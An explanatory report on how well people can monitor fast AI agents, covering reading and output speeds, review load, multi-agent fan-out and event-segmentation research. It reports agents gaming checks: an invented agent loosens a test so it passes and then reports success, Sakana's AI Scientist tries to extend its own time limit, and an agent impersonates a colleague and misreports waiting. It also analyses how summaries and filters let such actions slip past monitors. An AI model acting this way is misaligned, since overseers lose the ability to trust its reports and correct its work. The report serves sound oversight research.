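# How well people can follow fast, multi-step AI agents: speed, event boundaries, summaries and oversight screens

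## What agents do and what a human monitor must follow

An AI agent is software that pursues a task by taking many actions itself, such as running commands, editing files or clicking through web pages. Human oversight means following the agent closely enough to notice when it goes wrong and step in. A one-sentence request may lead to dozens of actions within minutes, most of them routine and perhaps one a mistake. How much a person can follow depends on how fast the actions come, how they divide into parts, and what the screen shows. Computer scientists have begun to study people, mostly programmers, who supervise agents. Psychologists have studied for much longer how people divide ongoing activity into events, though mostly with films and everyday actions.

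### From goal to trace

An agent differs from a chatbot because it has tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, describe two components. A large language model interprets the user's goal and breaks it into a plan, and an action layer carries out the plan through files, programs and outside services. The user delegates some judgment along with the labour. For example, someone who asks an agent to fix a failing test also leaves it to decide what caused the failure and what counts as a fix. Passi and Singh call the difference between the request and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap, and they expect some failures there however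 good agents become.

In a single action, the model usually writes a few lines of reasoning about what to do next, then issues a tool call, which is a structured instruction such as "open this file" or "run this command". The action ends when the tool returns a result, such as the file's text or an error message, which the model uses to reason about its next action. This cycle repeats until the agent stops. A monitor who reads only the tool calls will know that the agent ran a command but not what came back, and so will often not know why the agent took the next action.

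*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers roughly 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, one prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, though some prompts led to more than a hundred actions. People with expert knowledge of their task are best able to judge the agent's work, but they also have more of it to review, with about 12 actions and 3,200 words per prompt compared with about 5 actions and 600 words for novices.

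An invented example, used throughout, illustrates the monitor's problem. A programmer tells an agent to fix a failing test. A test is a small program that checks whether a larger one behaves correctly. The agent takes 60 actions in 6 minutes, an average of one every six seconds.

| What the agent is doing | Actions | Time, at an even pace |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code | 1–20 | 0:00–2:00 |
| Reproducing the failure | 21–28 | 2:00–2:48 |
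| Editing | 29–40 | 2:48–4:00 |
| Running tests | 41–55 | 4:00–5:30 |
| Reporting | 56–60 | 5:30–6:00 |

At action 47, the test still fails after the agent's repair, and instead of going back to the code, the agent loosens the test so that it passes. Suppose the test required an invoice total to be right to the cent, and now accepts anything within a dollar. The remaining test runs succeed, and the agent truthfully reports at the end that the test now passes. This is a silent defect, an error in an agent's work that triggers no failed check or other visible warning. Real systems have done similar things. Passi and Singh describe how the company Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research, in 2024. When experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit rather than make the experiments faster.

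An agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of actions, results and reasoning in one run. Hardly anyone reads all of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses "trace" to mean whatever information a system gives its user about its progress. The paper studies Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and whose trace contains the plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots at intervals and a final answer.

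A trace can leave out parts of the trajectory. If action 47 is an edit and the actions around it are tests, a screen that condenses actions 41 to 55 into "ran tests" gives the monitor no sign of the edit. A trace can also be wrong. One participant in the Magentic-UI research ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

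### Approving, watching and reviewing

Passi and Singh base their account of oversight partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test how well agents do ordinary research tasks. They divide oversight into steering before a run, monitoring during it and auditing after it. Approving individual actions involves both steering and monitoring, because the user decides beforehand which actions need permission and answers the requests while the agent works.

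A person who approves an agent's actions one at a time still has to remember what came before. An edit to a test file is not suspicious in itself, because programmers routinely correct faulty tests. To refuse action 47, the person has to remember from actions 21 to 28 that the test was right and the code was wrong. The approval request doesn't include that history, and experiments have to measure how often people then approve harmful steps. Many users stop approving actions individually as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure exceeded 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9%, which suggests that experienced users had changed how they supervised the agent rather than simply stopped. Anthropic has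 since made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans, so the agent no longer asks before every action (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

A person watching live must keep pace with the agent and pick out what matters while it carries on. If actions arrive at an even pace, action 47 is the newest item on the screen for six seconds, from 4:36 to 4:42. Prior knowledge can make this easier, as a laboratory researcher whom Passi and Singh call Ryo showed them. The task was to label each moment of a fruit fly's walk according to whether a leg was on the ground or swinging. Ryo plots the left and right front legs as two lines, and if they do not rise and fall alternately, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. A glance at the plot therefore checks many steps at once, but it can miss some errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others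 from one, and an agent that confuses them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible. The case also applies to live watching only by analogy, because the team does not watch its agents continuously and examines most of their work after the run.

Working programmers seem to rarely follow an agent's run as it happens. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 12 of them at the researchers' own company, instead skimmed or relied on rough cues, such as a run taking abnormally long. The researchers suspect that this worked because the developers handed over small tasks. Screen recordings in *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) give a somewhat different picture. Ten developers added features to an unfamiliar program with an agent's help. The four who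 both passed many tests and could explain their work had spent 24.7% of the session watching the agent, while the four who did worse on both counts had spent 11.3%. With only ten people, this is at most a hint that watching goes with better results, and an open window does not prove that anyone was reading it.

Someone who reviews an agent's work afterwards has no time pressure but must reconstruct what the agent did. One agent in the biology laboratory had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and off, averaging first for each fly and then across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the team noticed the error only when it retraced the steps. Ryo called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Retracing an agent's steps is slow. Passi and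 Singh cite a run in which five cooperating agents produced 90 messages and 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

Reviewers therefore take shortcuts. Several of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as proof of correct code. This is sensible when the tests are good but wrong for action 47, where the agent has altered the evidence the reviewer relies on. Developers know about the general danger. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a project on adjustable autonomy for coding agents, 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern. Even so, 11 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones.

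### Measuring whether someone has lost track

A human monitor has lost track of an agent when they can no longer say what it is doing, why, and whether it has gone wrong. Researchers have measured this in several ways, but each measure covers only part of it.

The most obvious measure is the share of errors that people find. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python programming tasks with an agent that sometimes delivered code with a silent defect. Participants found and repaired the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the defect, ranging from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Studies also need to measure how people judge correct work, because a monitor who rejects everything will miss no errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore mixed right and wrong answers and scored people on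 both.

Asking people about the work comes closer to measuring their understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their files, while the others wrote the code themselves with a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The agent group produced more accurate games but did much worse overall on questions about its own code, such as which functions it contained or what a given piece of it was for. It showed no such deficit on questions about how the page would change if a piece of code were altered. Qiao and colleagues asked developers to explain both how the work had proceeded, scored from 0 to 3, and how the solution functioned, scored from 0 to 4. One developer passed 112 of 136 tests but scored zero on every scored question. Finishing a task is thus poor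 evidence that the person followed the work. Both teams asked their questions only after the work was over. Stopping participants mid-run to ask what the agent was doing at that moment would be the most direct test of whether they had lost track.

Review time is easy to record but easy to misinterpret without a measure of accuracy. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. If a new screen halves reviewing time, it may have made checking easier, or it may only have led people to stop sooner.

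The last measure is how well confidence matches correctness. In 34 of 43 tasks where participants missed the silent defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, confidence was barely higher when they caught the defect (4.30) than when they missed it (4.12). This may matter more in practice than the miss rate, because monitors who don't realize they have lost track have no reason to stop the agent and go back.

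### Intake, understanding and attention

A programmer might miss action 47 because of a limit on intake, understanding or attention. The limit is on intake if the line went by too fast, or among too many others, for her to read it. This limit depends on the speed and volume of the trace. The limit is on understanding if she read the line but did not see that a one-dollar tolerance would hide the original fault. It is on attention if she could have read and understood the line but was thinking about something else by the fifth minute.

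The results of Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that participants were limited more by their understanding than by the amount they had to read. Each task concerned a single function, so there was little to read, and in 65 of the 71 silent-defect cases participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test. Much of that checking was irrelevant, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own work. In 35 cases a targeted check produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those the participant looked at the evidence and did not recognise what it meant. Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference.

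The effect of attention was less clear. In an earlier interview with the same team, one regular AI user described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. In the main experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The failure may have made people more alert, and a single success may have let them relax. Only six participants contributed to the second figure, though, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

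The limits call for different remedies. A slower stream or a shorter trace makes intake easier but doesn't help someone who would misread the crucial line anyway. A well-timed pause can restore attention, but not supply missing knowledge of invoices. The limits also affect what one can infer from a miss rate. People who review finished work can scroll back and reread a line, so even a very high miss rate in such a study is weak evidence about how fast a live stream may run.

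## How fast a stream, and how many streams, one person can follow

The easiest limit to measure on a person monitoring AI agents is how fast they can take in information. Psychologists have measured how fast people read, and testing companies measure how fast AI models write, which is far faster. The effect on oversight depends on how much of the output a person has to check, how long each check takes, and how many agents are running at once.

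### Reading, listening and looking

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. They read fiction slightly faster, at 260, because its words are shorter. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words per minute, according to *Does reading speed matter?*, an article on reading and education.

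An average reader reads 24 words in the six seconds between actions in the invoice example. That is enough time to read a one-line description of what the agent did, but not the file it opened or the error message it received.

People who want to go faster mostly have to read less. Brysbaert found no evidence that readers can shift to a faster mode, except by switching from reading to scanning, where they search a text for something and skip the rest. Scanning works well for a monitor who knows what to look for, such as the name of a file the agent should leave alone. But it works badly for action 47, where the agent loosens the test, because someone scanning for the word "error" will find many matches before that action and none after it.

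Speech can be sped up more than reading because it starts out slower. Brysbaert's data put reading aloud at 183 words per minute. *A Lingering Question Addressed*, a paper comparing reading and listening, cites several studies in which listeners still understood speech well at up to 275 words per minute, one and a half times that rate. Twice the reading-aloud rate would be 366 words per minute, which is beyond what those studies support. The paper concludes that the most efficient listening rate is very close to the reading rate. This suggests that much of the limit comes from processing language rather than moving the eyes, and that spoken commentary would not let a person follow a much faster agent than text would.

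People can read somewhat faster when they don't have to move their eyes. Experimenters test this by showing words one after another at the same spot on a screen. *Does reading speed matter?* reports that the fastest confirmed reading with comprehension in English under these conditions is about 800 words per minute. This is a laboratory record, too fast to assume for a working day.

Pictures don't solve the problem. People can recognise a scene in a fraction of a second because they only have to match it to something familiar, but to follow a plan they have to relate each new step to earlier ones. Someone monitoring an agent can recognise a test file from a glimpse of a screenshot, but whether the agent should be changing that file depends on earlier actions that are no longer on the screen. Films can change shots every few seconds without losing their viewers, but film-makers choose and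 order the shots so that people can follow them, and nobody does this for an agent's actions.

Checking code is slower than reading prose. Guidance on formal inspections, in which programmers check code line by line for defects, usually recommends a few hundred lines an hour at most, or roughly one line every 10 to 20 seconds. Even on the single-function tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants who caught the defect took nearly 11 minutes on average. For someone judging an agent's work, 238 words per minute is therefore an optimistic estimate.

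### What agents put out

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers report their speed in tokens per second. *GPT-6 Astra*, a profile of an OpenAI model by the testing company Artificial Analysis, equates a million tokens with about 1,500 A4 pages. At 500 words a page, a token averages three quarters of a word, so one token per second is 45 words per minute. The table uses this rate to convert speeds from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in early November 2026. The words in brackets are settings for how much effort the model puts into a task.

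| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of average reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 67 | 3,000 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 89 | 4,000 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 94 | 4,200 | 18 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 71,000 | 300 |

Celeris-1 was the fastest model on the list but far from the most capable. Even the slowest of the four models writes almost four times as fast as the fastest reading speed recorded in a laboratory.

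These figures cover only the time when the model is producing text. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* uses a stricter definition, which divides the output by the whole length of a request, including the wait before the first token. The company's later figures for GPT-6 Astra are 45 to 49 tokens per second, still more than 2,000 words per minute. An agent also pauses while its commands run, and many products hide or condense the model's reasoning, so the text seen by a person monitoring the agent usually grows more slowly than the table suggests. But token speeds leave out whatever the tools return, such as a long file that arrives all at once when the agent opens it.

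An agent's output speed also depends partly on its settings. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 52.8 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5 and mentions a fast mode at about 2.5 times the standard speed. Fast mode raises the output from about 2,400 words per minute to 5,900, but doesn't change how fast a person can read.

How much there is to read depends on the task. At 238 words per minute, reading the output from an average Claude Code prompt would take ten minutes. The output from a novice's prompt would take about two and a half minutes, and the output from an expert's would take over 13. Anthropic found that the median turn, from when the agent starts work until it next stops, lasts about 45 seconds. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the reading time is based on an average and the turn length is a median from a different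 set of sessions, but they suggest that reading everything often takes longer than the run.

In its benchmarks, Artificial Analysis calculates the time per task by dividing a model's output by its speed, so multiplying that time by the speed gives the amount of text. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra takes 19.2 minutes per task at 45 tokens per second, which comes to about 39,000 words, or more than two and a half hours of reading. At its lowest setting, it takes 3.1 minutes and writes about 6,800 words, or almost half an hour of reading. Most of this text is probably reasoning that no user would see. A monitor who wanted to check it would have to choose which parts to read.

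Run lengths vary even more than speeds. Artificial Analysis reported that on the same benchmark in November 2026, GPT-6 Luna at low effort averaged 0.6 minutes per task, while Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort averaged 41.5. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, the newer GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra takes the same steps in about half the time, a person monitoring it has about half as long to follow each one, but if it saves time by taking fewer steps, there may be less to follow.

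The longest agent runs now last far longer than a person would sit and watch. Anthropic found that the 99.9th-percentile length of a Claude Code turn rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that, with auto mode, Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, described an agent that he started at 10 p.m. and that worked until 5 a.m., producing three sets of proposed code changes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents the Fable 5 model as suited to tasks lasting days.

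If Zhou's agent had acted every six seconds, it would have taken 4,200 actions overnight. Checking them at 15 seconds each would take 17 and a half hours. Long traces are also a problem for researchers who study agent failures. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) dropped seven traces of more than 200,000 characters because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass". In ordinary prose, 200,000 characters would be about 33,000 words, which would take well over two hours to read.

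### When actions arrive faster than anyone can check them

A simple formula from the study of queues tells whether a monitor can keep up:

load = arrival rate × review time

At a load of 1, the monitor checks actions exactly as fast as the agent takes them. Below 1 the monitor has time to spare, and above 1 unread actions pile up until the run ends.

In the invoice example, an action arrives every six seconds. Suppose the programmer needs 15 seconds to check each one, which is enough time to read about 60 words at an average rate but not to think about them. The load is 15 / 6 = 2.5. When the agent finishes after six minutes, she has checked 24 actions and needs another nine minutes for the remaining 36. The agent loosens the test at 4:36, in action 47, while she is still checking action 19, in which it was reading code. If she continues in order, she reaches action 47 at 11:30, five and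 a half minutes after the agent reported success.

She could instead skip to the newest action each time she finishes a check. This keeps her up to date, but she still sees only 24 of the 60 actions. In the example, she starts checking action 46 at 4:30 and looks up at 4:45 to find action 48 on the screen, so she misses action 47, the one that mattered.

One advantage of reading in order is that it covers the early actions, where many errors enter. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The fault that led to the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. At a load of 2.5, someone reading in order would reach that point when 45% of the run had passed, in time to stop the agent. But she would have to recognise the fault from the action itself, which may be hard, because the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was another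 67% of the run. Reading in order would not catch action 47, which comes too late in its run, because a monitor at a load of 2.5 has covered only the first 40% of the actions by the end.

The formula is also crude because actions differ in how much checking they need. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run had 98 actions in 22 minutes, or one every 13 seconds. At 15 seconds per check the load would be just over 1, but a monitor wouldn't need 15 seconds to check each repeat of the same message. Only the renaming and the misdirected question changed anything outside the agent, and a monitor who saw just those two actions would have learned most of what mattered about the run.

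The two ways to reduce the load without slowing the agent are therefore to show fewer items on the screen and to make each item quicker to check. The table gives some options for the invoice example, assuming the agent changes a file in each of its 12 editing actions and in action 47.

| What the programmer checks | Items | Seconds each | Load | When she reaches action 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, in order | 60 | 15 | 2.5 | 11:30 |
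| File changes only | 13 | 15 | 0.54 | 5:48 |
| A summary of each phase | 5 | 30 | 0.42 | 5:30, if the summary mentions it |
| The tenth of the actions that a filter passes on | 6 | 15 | 0.25 | 4:36 at the earliest, if the filter passes it on |

Phase summaries cut the load from 2.5 to 0.42, but they help only if she can trust them to include the edit among the test runs. Before auto mode existed, Zhou built a filter at Nuro that sent each pending action to a small model, automatically approved the routine 90% and sent sensitive ones to a person. A filter like this has the same weakness as the summaries, because it could easily have treated action 47 as routine.

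The second row shows why an average load can mislead. At 0.54 the programmer should have nearly half her time free, but the 12 edits arrive within 72 seconds, between 2:48 and 4:00, and take her three minutes to check. She is still checking them when the agent loosens the test, and she gets to that change 12 seconds before the run ends. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes speed (output per unit of time) from pace (how that speed is spread over time). Here, spreading the edits evenly over the six minutes would have let her check each one as it appeared.

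A backlog delays review and can also make an agent's earlier choices harder to undo. Reichel and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses a software component, then builds other parts and tests around it. By the time a developer looks, undoing the choice means redoing the rest. They add that stopping the agent too early is also a problem, since the developer may not yet know enough to decide.

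All of this is arithmetic, and nobody seems to have tested it directly. A brief search found no experiment that varied an agent's speed and measured how much the person monitoring it understood. Studies of people overseeing agents have varied other things. Dissanayake and colleagues varied the kind of defect, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues varied how the trace was presented. *AgentGUI* (2026) compared two interfaces by timing eight people as they looked up facts in recorded trajectories. Reichel and colleagues plan to compare continuous monitoring, pauses before important decisions and review afterwards, which would vary when people step in but not how fast the agent works.

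It would not be hard to run the missing experiment by replaying the same recorded trajectory at several speeds and stopping it partway to question participants. This would show at what speed understanding breaks down, and whether it does so gradually or all at once. Until someone runs it, the 15 seconds in the example is a guess. If the true figure were 5 seconds, the load would be 0.83 and a careful monitor could keep up.

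### Several agents at once

Many people run more than one agent. Zhou told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to. A single session can also contain several streams, because some agents hand parts of a task to subagents that run at the same time.

Robotics researchers met this problem first. Olsen and Wood developed an equation for fan-out, the largest number of robots that one person can manage at once:

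fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

*Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) describes neglect time as how long a robot can go without attention, and interaction time as how long a person must spend on it before it can go without attention again. For the invoice agent, the neglect time is the six-minute run and the interaction time is the two and a half minutes it takes to read five summaries. The fan-out is (6 + 2.5) / 2.5 = 3.4, so the programmer could keep three such agents busy.

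Fan-out is always 1 plus 1 divided by the load. The load from the summaries is 0.42, which is the interaction time divided by the neglect time. The formula adds 1 because each agent is idle while the programmer reviews it. If the agents kept working during reviews, she could keep up with only 2.4 of them. If she checked every action, the load would be 2.5 and the fan-out would be 1.4, which in practice means one agent.

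So longer runs do not by themselves let a person supervise more agents. An agent that works for an hour can be left alone for an hour, but it also produces ten times as much as one that works for six minutes. If review time grows in proportion, the fan-out stays at 3.4. It rises only if review time grows more slowly than run time, for example because the reviewer checks the result instead of the steps. Zhou's overnight agents work on tasks with a measurable score, so he can quickly see whether the score went up, though he still has to trust that it went up for the right reasons. Faster agents lower the fan-out if review time stays the same. If the same 60 actions took three minutes instead of six, it would fall to 2.2.

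The basic formula leaves out waiting. According to Bahodi and colleagues, Cummings and colleagues added three kinds of delay to it: the time a robot with a problem waits while the operator deals with another one, the time the operator needs after each switch to work out what is going on, and the time needed to fix the problem. Including these delays cut the number of vehicles one operator could manage by 36% to 67%. The same reductions would take the programmer from 3.4 agents to between 2.2 and 1.1. Those percentages come from unmanned vehicles and are unlikely to carry over exactly, but delays surely reduce the number of agents she can manage too. If she needs one minute to remember what each agent was supposed to do, her interaction time rises to three and a half minutes and the fan-out drops to 2.7.

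Waits also get much longer as a person nears full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average wait is load / (1 − load) times the average review time. With 30-second reviews, a request waits about 21 seconds on average at a load of 0.42 and four and a half minutes at a load of 0.9. An agent that needs urgent help may not be able to wait that long, so someone supervising several agents should probably run fewer than the fan-out formula allows.

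Bahodi and colleagues tested how the number of robots affects the people monitoring them. They asked 22 participants, mostly students, to monitor simulated robots on a map, and analysed the results of 21. Every five seconds, a robot began to drift 15 degrees off its planned path. Participants had six seconds to redirect it before it stopped or corrected itself. Each person did this with three robots and with six, and with and without warning icons in a list beside the map.

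Drifting robots appeared at the same rate in every condition, so adding robots gave people more places to look but no more problems to solve. Without warnings, participants took 1.2 seconds longer on average to redirect a drifting robot when there were six robots than when there were three. With warnings, the difference was 0.2 seconds, too small to distinguish from chance. With six robots, the median number that came to a complete stop was two when there were no warnings and zero when there were.

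This is partly encouraging for anyone who wants to supervise many agents. Much of the difficulty of watching six robots seems to have been in finding the one in trouble, and an icon removed most of that difficulty. But the simulation could always detect when a robot had left its path. If an agent loosens a test and then passes it, a warning system has nothing obvious to detect, and the programmer would see icons indicating that all is well. The sessions were also short, at two and a half minutes per condition, and the remedy was always the same couple of clicks, whereas reading up on what an agent has been doing for the past hour takes longer.

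Participants also rated the robots' automation as more capable when there were six robots, although the software was the same in both conditions. They may have noticed that each robot went wrong half as often, since the same number of problems was spread over twice as many robots.

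## How people divide ongoing activity into events

People divide ongoing activity into stretches that psychologists call events. Someone watching a cook sees her chop the onions and then fry them, not several hundred hand movements. The load formula, by contrast, treats an agent's run as a series of separate actions. Psychologists have studied how people find the boundaries between events mostly with films and slides of everyday activities, and sometimes with stories, so anything their results imply about AI agents is an inference.

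### Marking boundaries with a button

In 1973, the psychologist Darren Newtson introduced a simple way to find out where people see event boundaries. He showed people films of everyday activities, such as a person filling in a questionnaire, and asked them to press a button whenever one unit of activity ended and another began. Experimenters can ask for the smallest units that seem meaningful (fine grain) or the largest (coarse grain). *Event Perception* (Zacks, Speer and colleagues, 2007), a review of this research, reports that people need only a little practice, agree well with one another, and press at much the same moments when they repeat the task.

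The agreement is far from complete, though. In *Event segmentation ability uniquely predicts event memory*, Sargent, Zacks and colleagues (2013) analysed the button presses that 208 adults aged 20 to 79 made to mark event boundaries in films of someone making breakfast, setting up for a party and planting window boxes. For each second of film, the researchers calculated what share of the group had marked a boundary, and correlated each person's presses with those shares. They rescaled each correlation so that 0 was the lowest score possible with that person's number of presses and 1 was the highest. The average was just under 0.6. Because there is no independent standard for where an event ends, researchers also usually use agreement with the group to measure how well a person segments.

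Some boundaries are more obvious than others. In *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts*, Lee and Chen (2024) had 28 people mark boundaries in short films. They classed each boundary as weak, moderate or strong by how many people had marked it, and checked this classification against ratings by four other viewers. In a simple list of boundaries, a phase change that nine out of ten people notice looks the same as one that only three notice.

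The length of the units also varies between studies. Sargent and colleagues' participants marked a fine boundary every 10 seconds on average and a coarse one every 26. Hard, Recchia and Tversky (2011) used other films in *The Shape of Action* and got averages of 6.8 and 42 seconds. The agent in the invoice example acts every six seconds, which is more often than people marked the smallest meaningful units in either study. These averages don't show the fastest pace people can follow, because participants chose the units themselves and the films ran at a natural pace. But they suggest that if the agent worked several times faster, a viewer would have to group several actions into one unit or stop following them.

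### From prediction to boundary

The leading explanation of why people see boundaries between events is event segmentation theory, which Zacks and colleagues set out in their review. In their example, a viewer watches a man washing dishes. He takes a plate from a pile, scrapes it and puts it in the sink, then does the same with a second plate. By now the viewer has an event model, a working picture of what is happening, and uses it to predict what comes next. She expects more scraping because the man's movements have been regular, scraping one plate usually leads to scraping another, and he seems to want to scrape them all. Her general knowledge of such activities also shapes the model. As long as her predictions hold, she saves effort by keeping the model stable and largely closed to new details.

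After the last plate, her predictions fail because the man might turn on the tap, dry his hands or leave the room. The mismatch between what she predicts and what she sees, called prediction error, rises sharply. According to the theory, this rise makes her drop the old model and briefly let what she is seeing shape a new one. Once the new model predicts well, the error falls and the model stays stable again. She experiences the stable period as an event and the moment of updating as a boundary.

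The invoice agent's first phase would work in much the same way. After the agent has opened a few files, a programmer expects it to open another. That prediction is wrong at action 21, when the agent tries to reproduce the failure instead.

People seem to divide activity into events without being asked. In a brain-imaging experiment that Zacks and colleagues describe, participants first just watched films and marked the boundaries only later. During the first viewing, activity in several brain regions had risen at the moments that participants later marked, and more so at coarse boundaries than at fine ones. *Dynamic prediction during perception of everyday events* (Eisenberg, Zacks and Flores, 2018) reports direct evidence that prediction gets harder around boundaries. The study tracked when viewers looked at an object that an actor was about to touch. They looked at it later, closer to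 the moment of contact, around boundaries than in the middle of an event.

### Small events inside large ones

Each plate the man scrapes is a small event within the larger event of scraping the dishes, which is part of washing up. When people segment the same film twice, once finely and once coarsely, their coarse boundaries tend to fall close to fine ones and usually just after them, as expected if a large event ends when its last part does. This nesting appears to help people use what they see. In experiments that Zacks and colleagues review, participants watched a film of someone assembling a television cart and then built one themselves, and those whose fine units nested more neatly within their coarse ones did better.

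Newtson thought that people divide an activity into the largest units that still make sense to them, and switch to smaller ones when something surprises or confuses them. Zacks and colleagues think that people use units of several sizes at once and choose which to attend to. In their account, viewers of a confusing activity are left with only the small units because they can no longer predict over long stretches. On either account, a programmer who no longer understands what an agent is doing would have to follow single actions. She would then fall behind, because in the invoice example she needs 15 seconds to check an action that lasts six.

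People usually mark an event boundary because something has changed. In one set of studies that Zacks and colleagues describe, readers segmented stories about a child's day. They tended to mark boundaries where the time, place, object or character, cause, or goal changed, and were more likely to do so when more of these changed at once. Zacks, Speer and Reynolds likewise concluded in *Segmentation in Reading and Film Comprehension* (2009) that processing such changes is an important part of how people segment. The results for text are useful here because most agent traces are largely text.

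Viewers also use movement to divide activity, but mainly into small units. When participants watched animated shapes, the shapes' speed and position predicted fine boundaries better than coarse ones. Speed and position also predicted boundaries less well when people had controlled the shapes in a game than when the shapes moved at random. Viewers probably relied more on the shapes' apparent goals to find the larger units.

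When people watch a human actor, the actor's body can give them clues about where one event ends and the next begins. *The role of event understanding in guiding attentional selection in real-world scenes*, a review of where people look, reports that viewers look more at actors' hands at fine boundaries and more at their faces at coarse ones, perhaps to work out the next goal. An AI agent has no hands or face to watch, and in a plain log, an action that begins a new phase looks just like the line before it. If the trace shows the agent's reasoning, a line such as "now I'll run the tests" is the closest equivalent to an actor's glance at the next object.

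### Where viewers spend their time

If people have more to process at event boundaries, they should slow down there when they can set their own pace. Hard and colleagues tested this with 40 students. They filmed people cleaning a room, eating breakfast, putting on make-up and assembling a television cart, then turned each film into a slideshow of 156 to 247 stills, one per second of film. Each student pressed the space bar to advance through one slideshow and could not go back. The students then wrote down all the actions they remembered, and finally divided the original film into events at three or more levels of detail.

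The students looked longest at slides that they later marked as coarse boundaries, followed by intermediate boundaries, fine boundaries and slides within a unit. They spent an average of 1.03 seconds on a slide at a coarse boundary, compared with 0.80 seconds on slides overall. The amount each picture differed from the previous one accounted for the extra time at fine boundaries but only part of it at coarser ones, so the students were not just reacting to bigger movements. They also began to slow down about three slides before a boundary, while the pictures began to change more only one slide before. Actors often look towards the next object before they finish with the current one, and the students may have noticed such cues.

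Students who spent relatively more time on coarse boundaries recalled more actions (a correlation of 0.46), while total viewing time had no reliable relationship with recall. A correlation among 39 students doesn't prove that lingering at boundaries improves memory, but it suggests that extra time is more useful at some points than at others. An agent that acts every six seconds gives the person monitoring it no more time to take in its first edit than the twelfth file it opens.

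In a second experiment, 40 other students each saw 60 slides from every activity, half of them from boundaries. Those who saw the slides in order spent 1.1 seconds on each. Those who saw the same slides scrambled, and so could not use one to predict the next, spent 2.2 seconds. All 20 students in the first group looked longer at boundary slides, as did 16 of the 20 in the second, which suggests that these slides are informative even out of context. A feed that mixes the actions of several agents might also slow a reader down by making the next action harder to predict, although the scrambling in the experiment was far more extreme.

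People can pay more attention to an event and still miss other things on the screen. In *Visual target detection is impaired at event boundaries*, Huff, Papenmeier and Zacks (2012) used short animated football clips. They first established that people see a boundary when the ball passes from one team to the other. They then asked participants to track 4 of the 10 players while watching for a target that appeared for 120 milliseconds. Participants detected the target less accurately when it appeared at a change of possession.

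This may be consistent with the slideshow results, because viewers can concentrate on the new event at the expense of whatever else is on the screen. Other researchers found that people reacted faster at boundaries when the change they had to detect covered the whole picture, so that it didn't matter where they were looking. The football task was also unusually demanding, and its targets were far briefer than any warning on an oversight screen. Someone monitoring an agent could still be slower to notice a small icon in a corner just as the agent moves from editing to testing.

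### What people remember across a boundary

Several experiments suggest that people find it harder to retrieve information from an event once it has ended, as we would expect if they replace their event model at each boundary.

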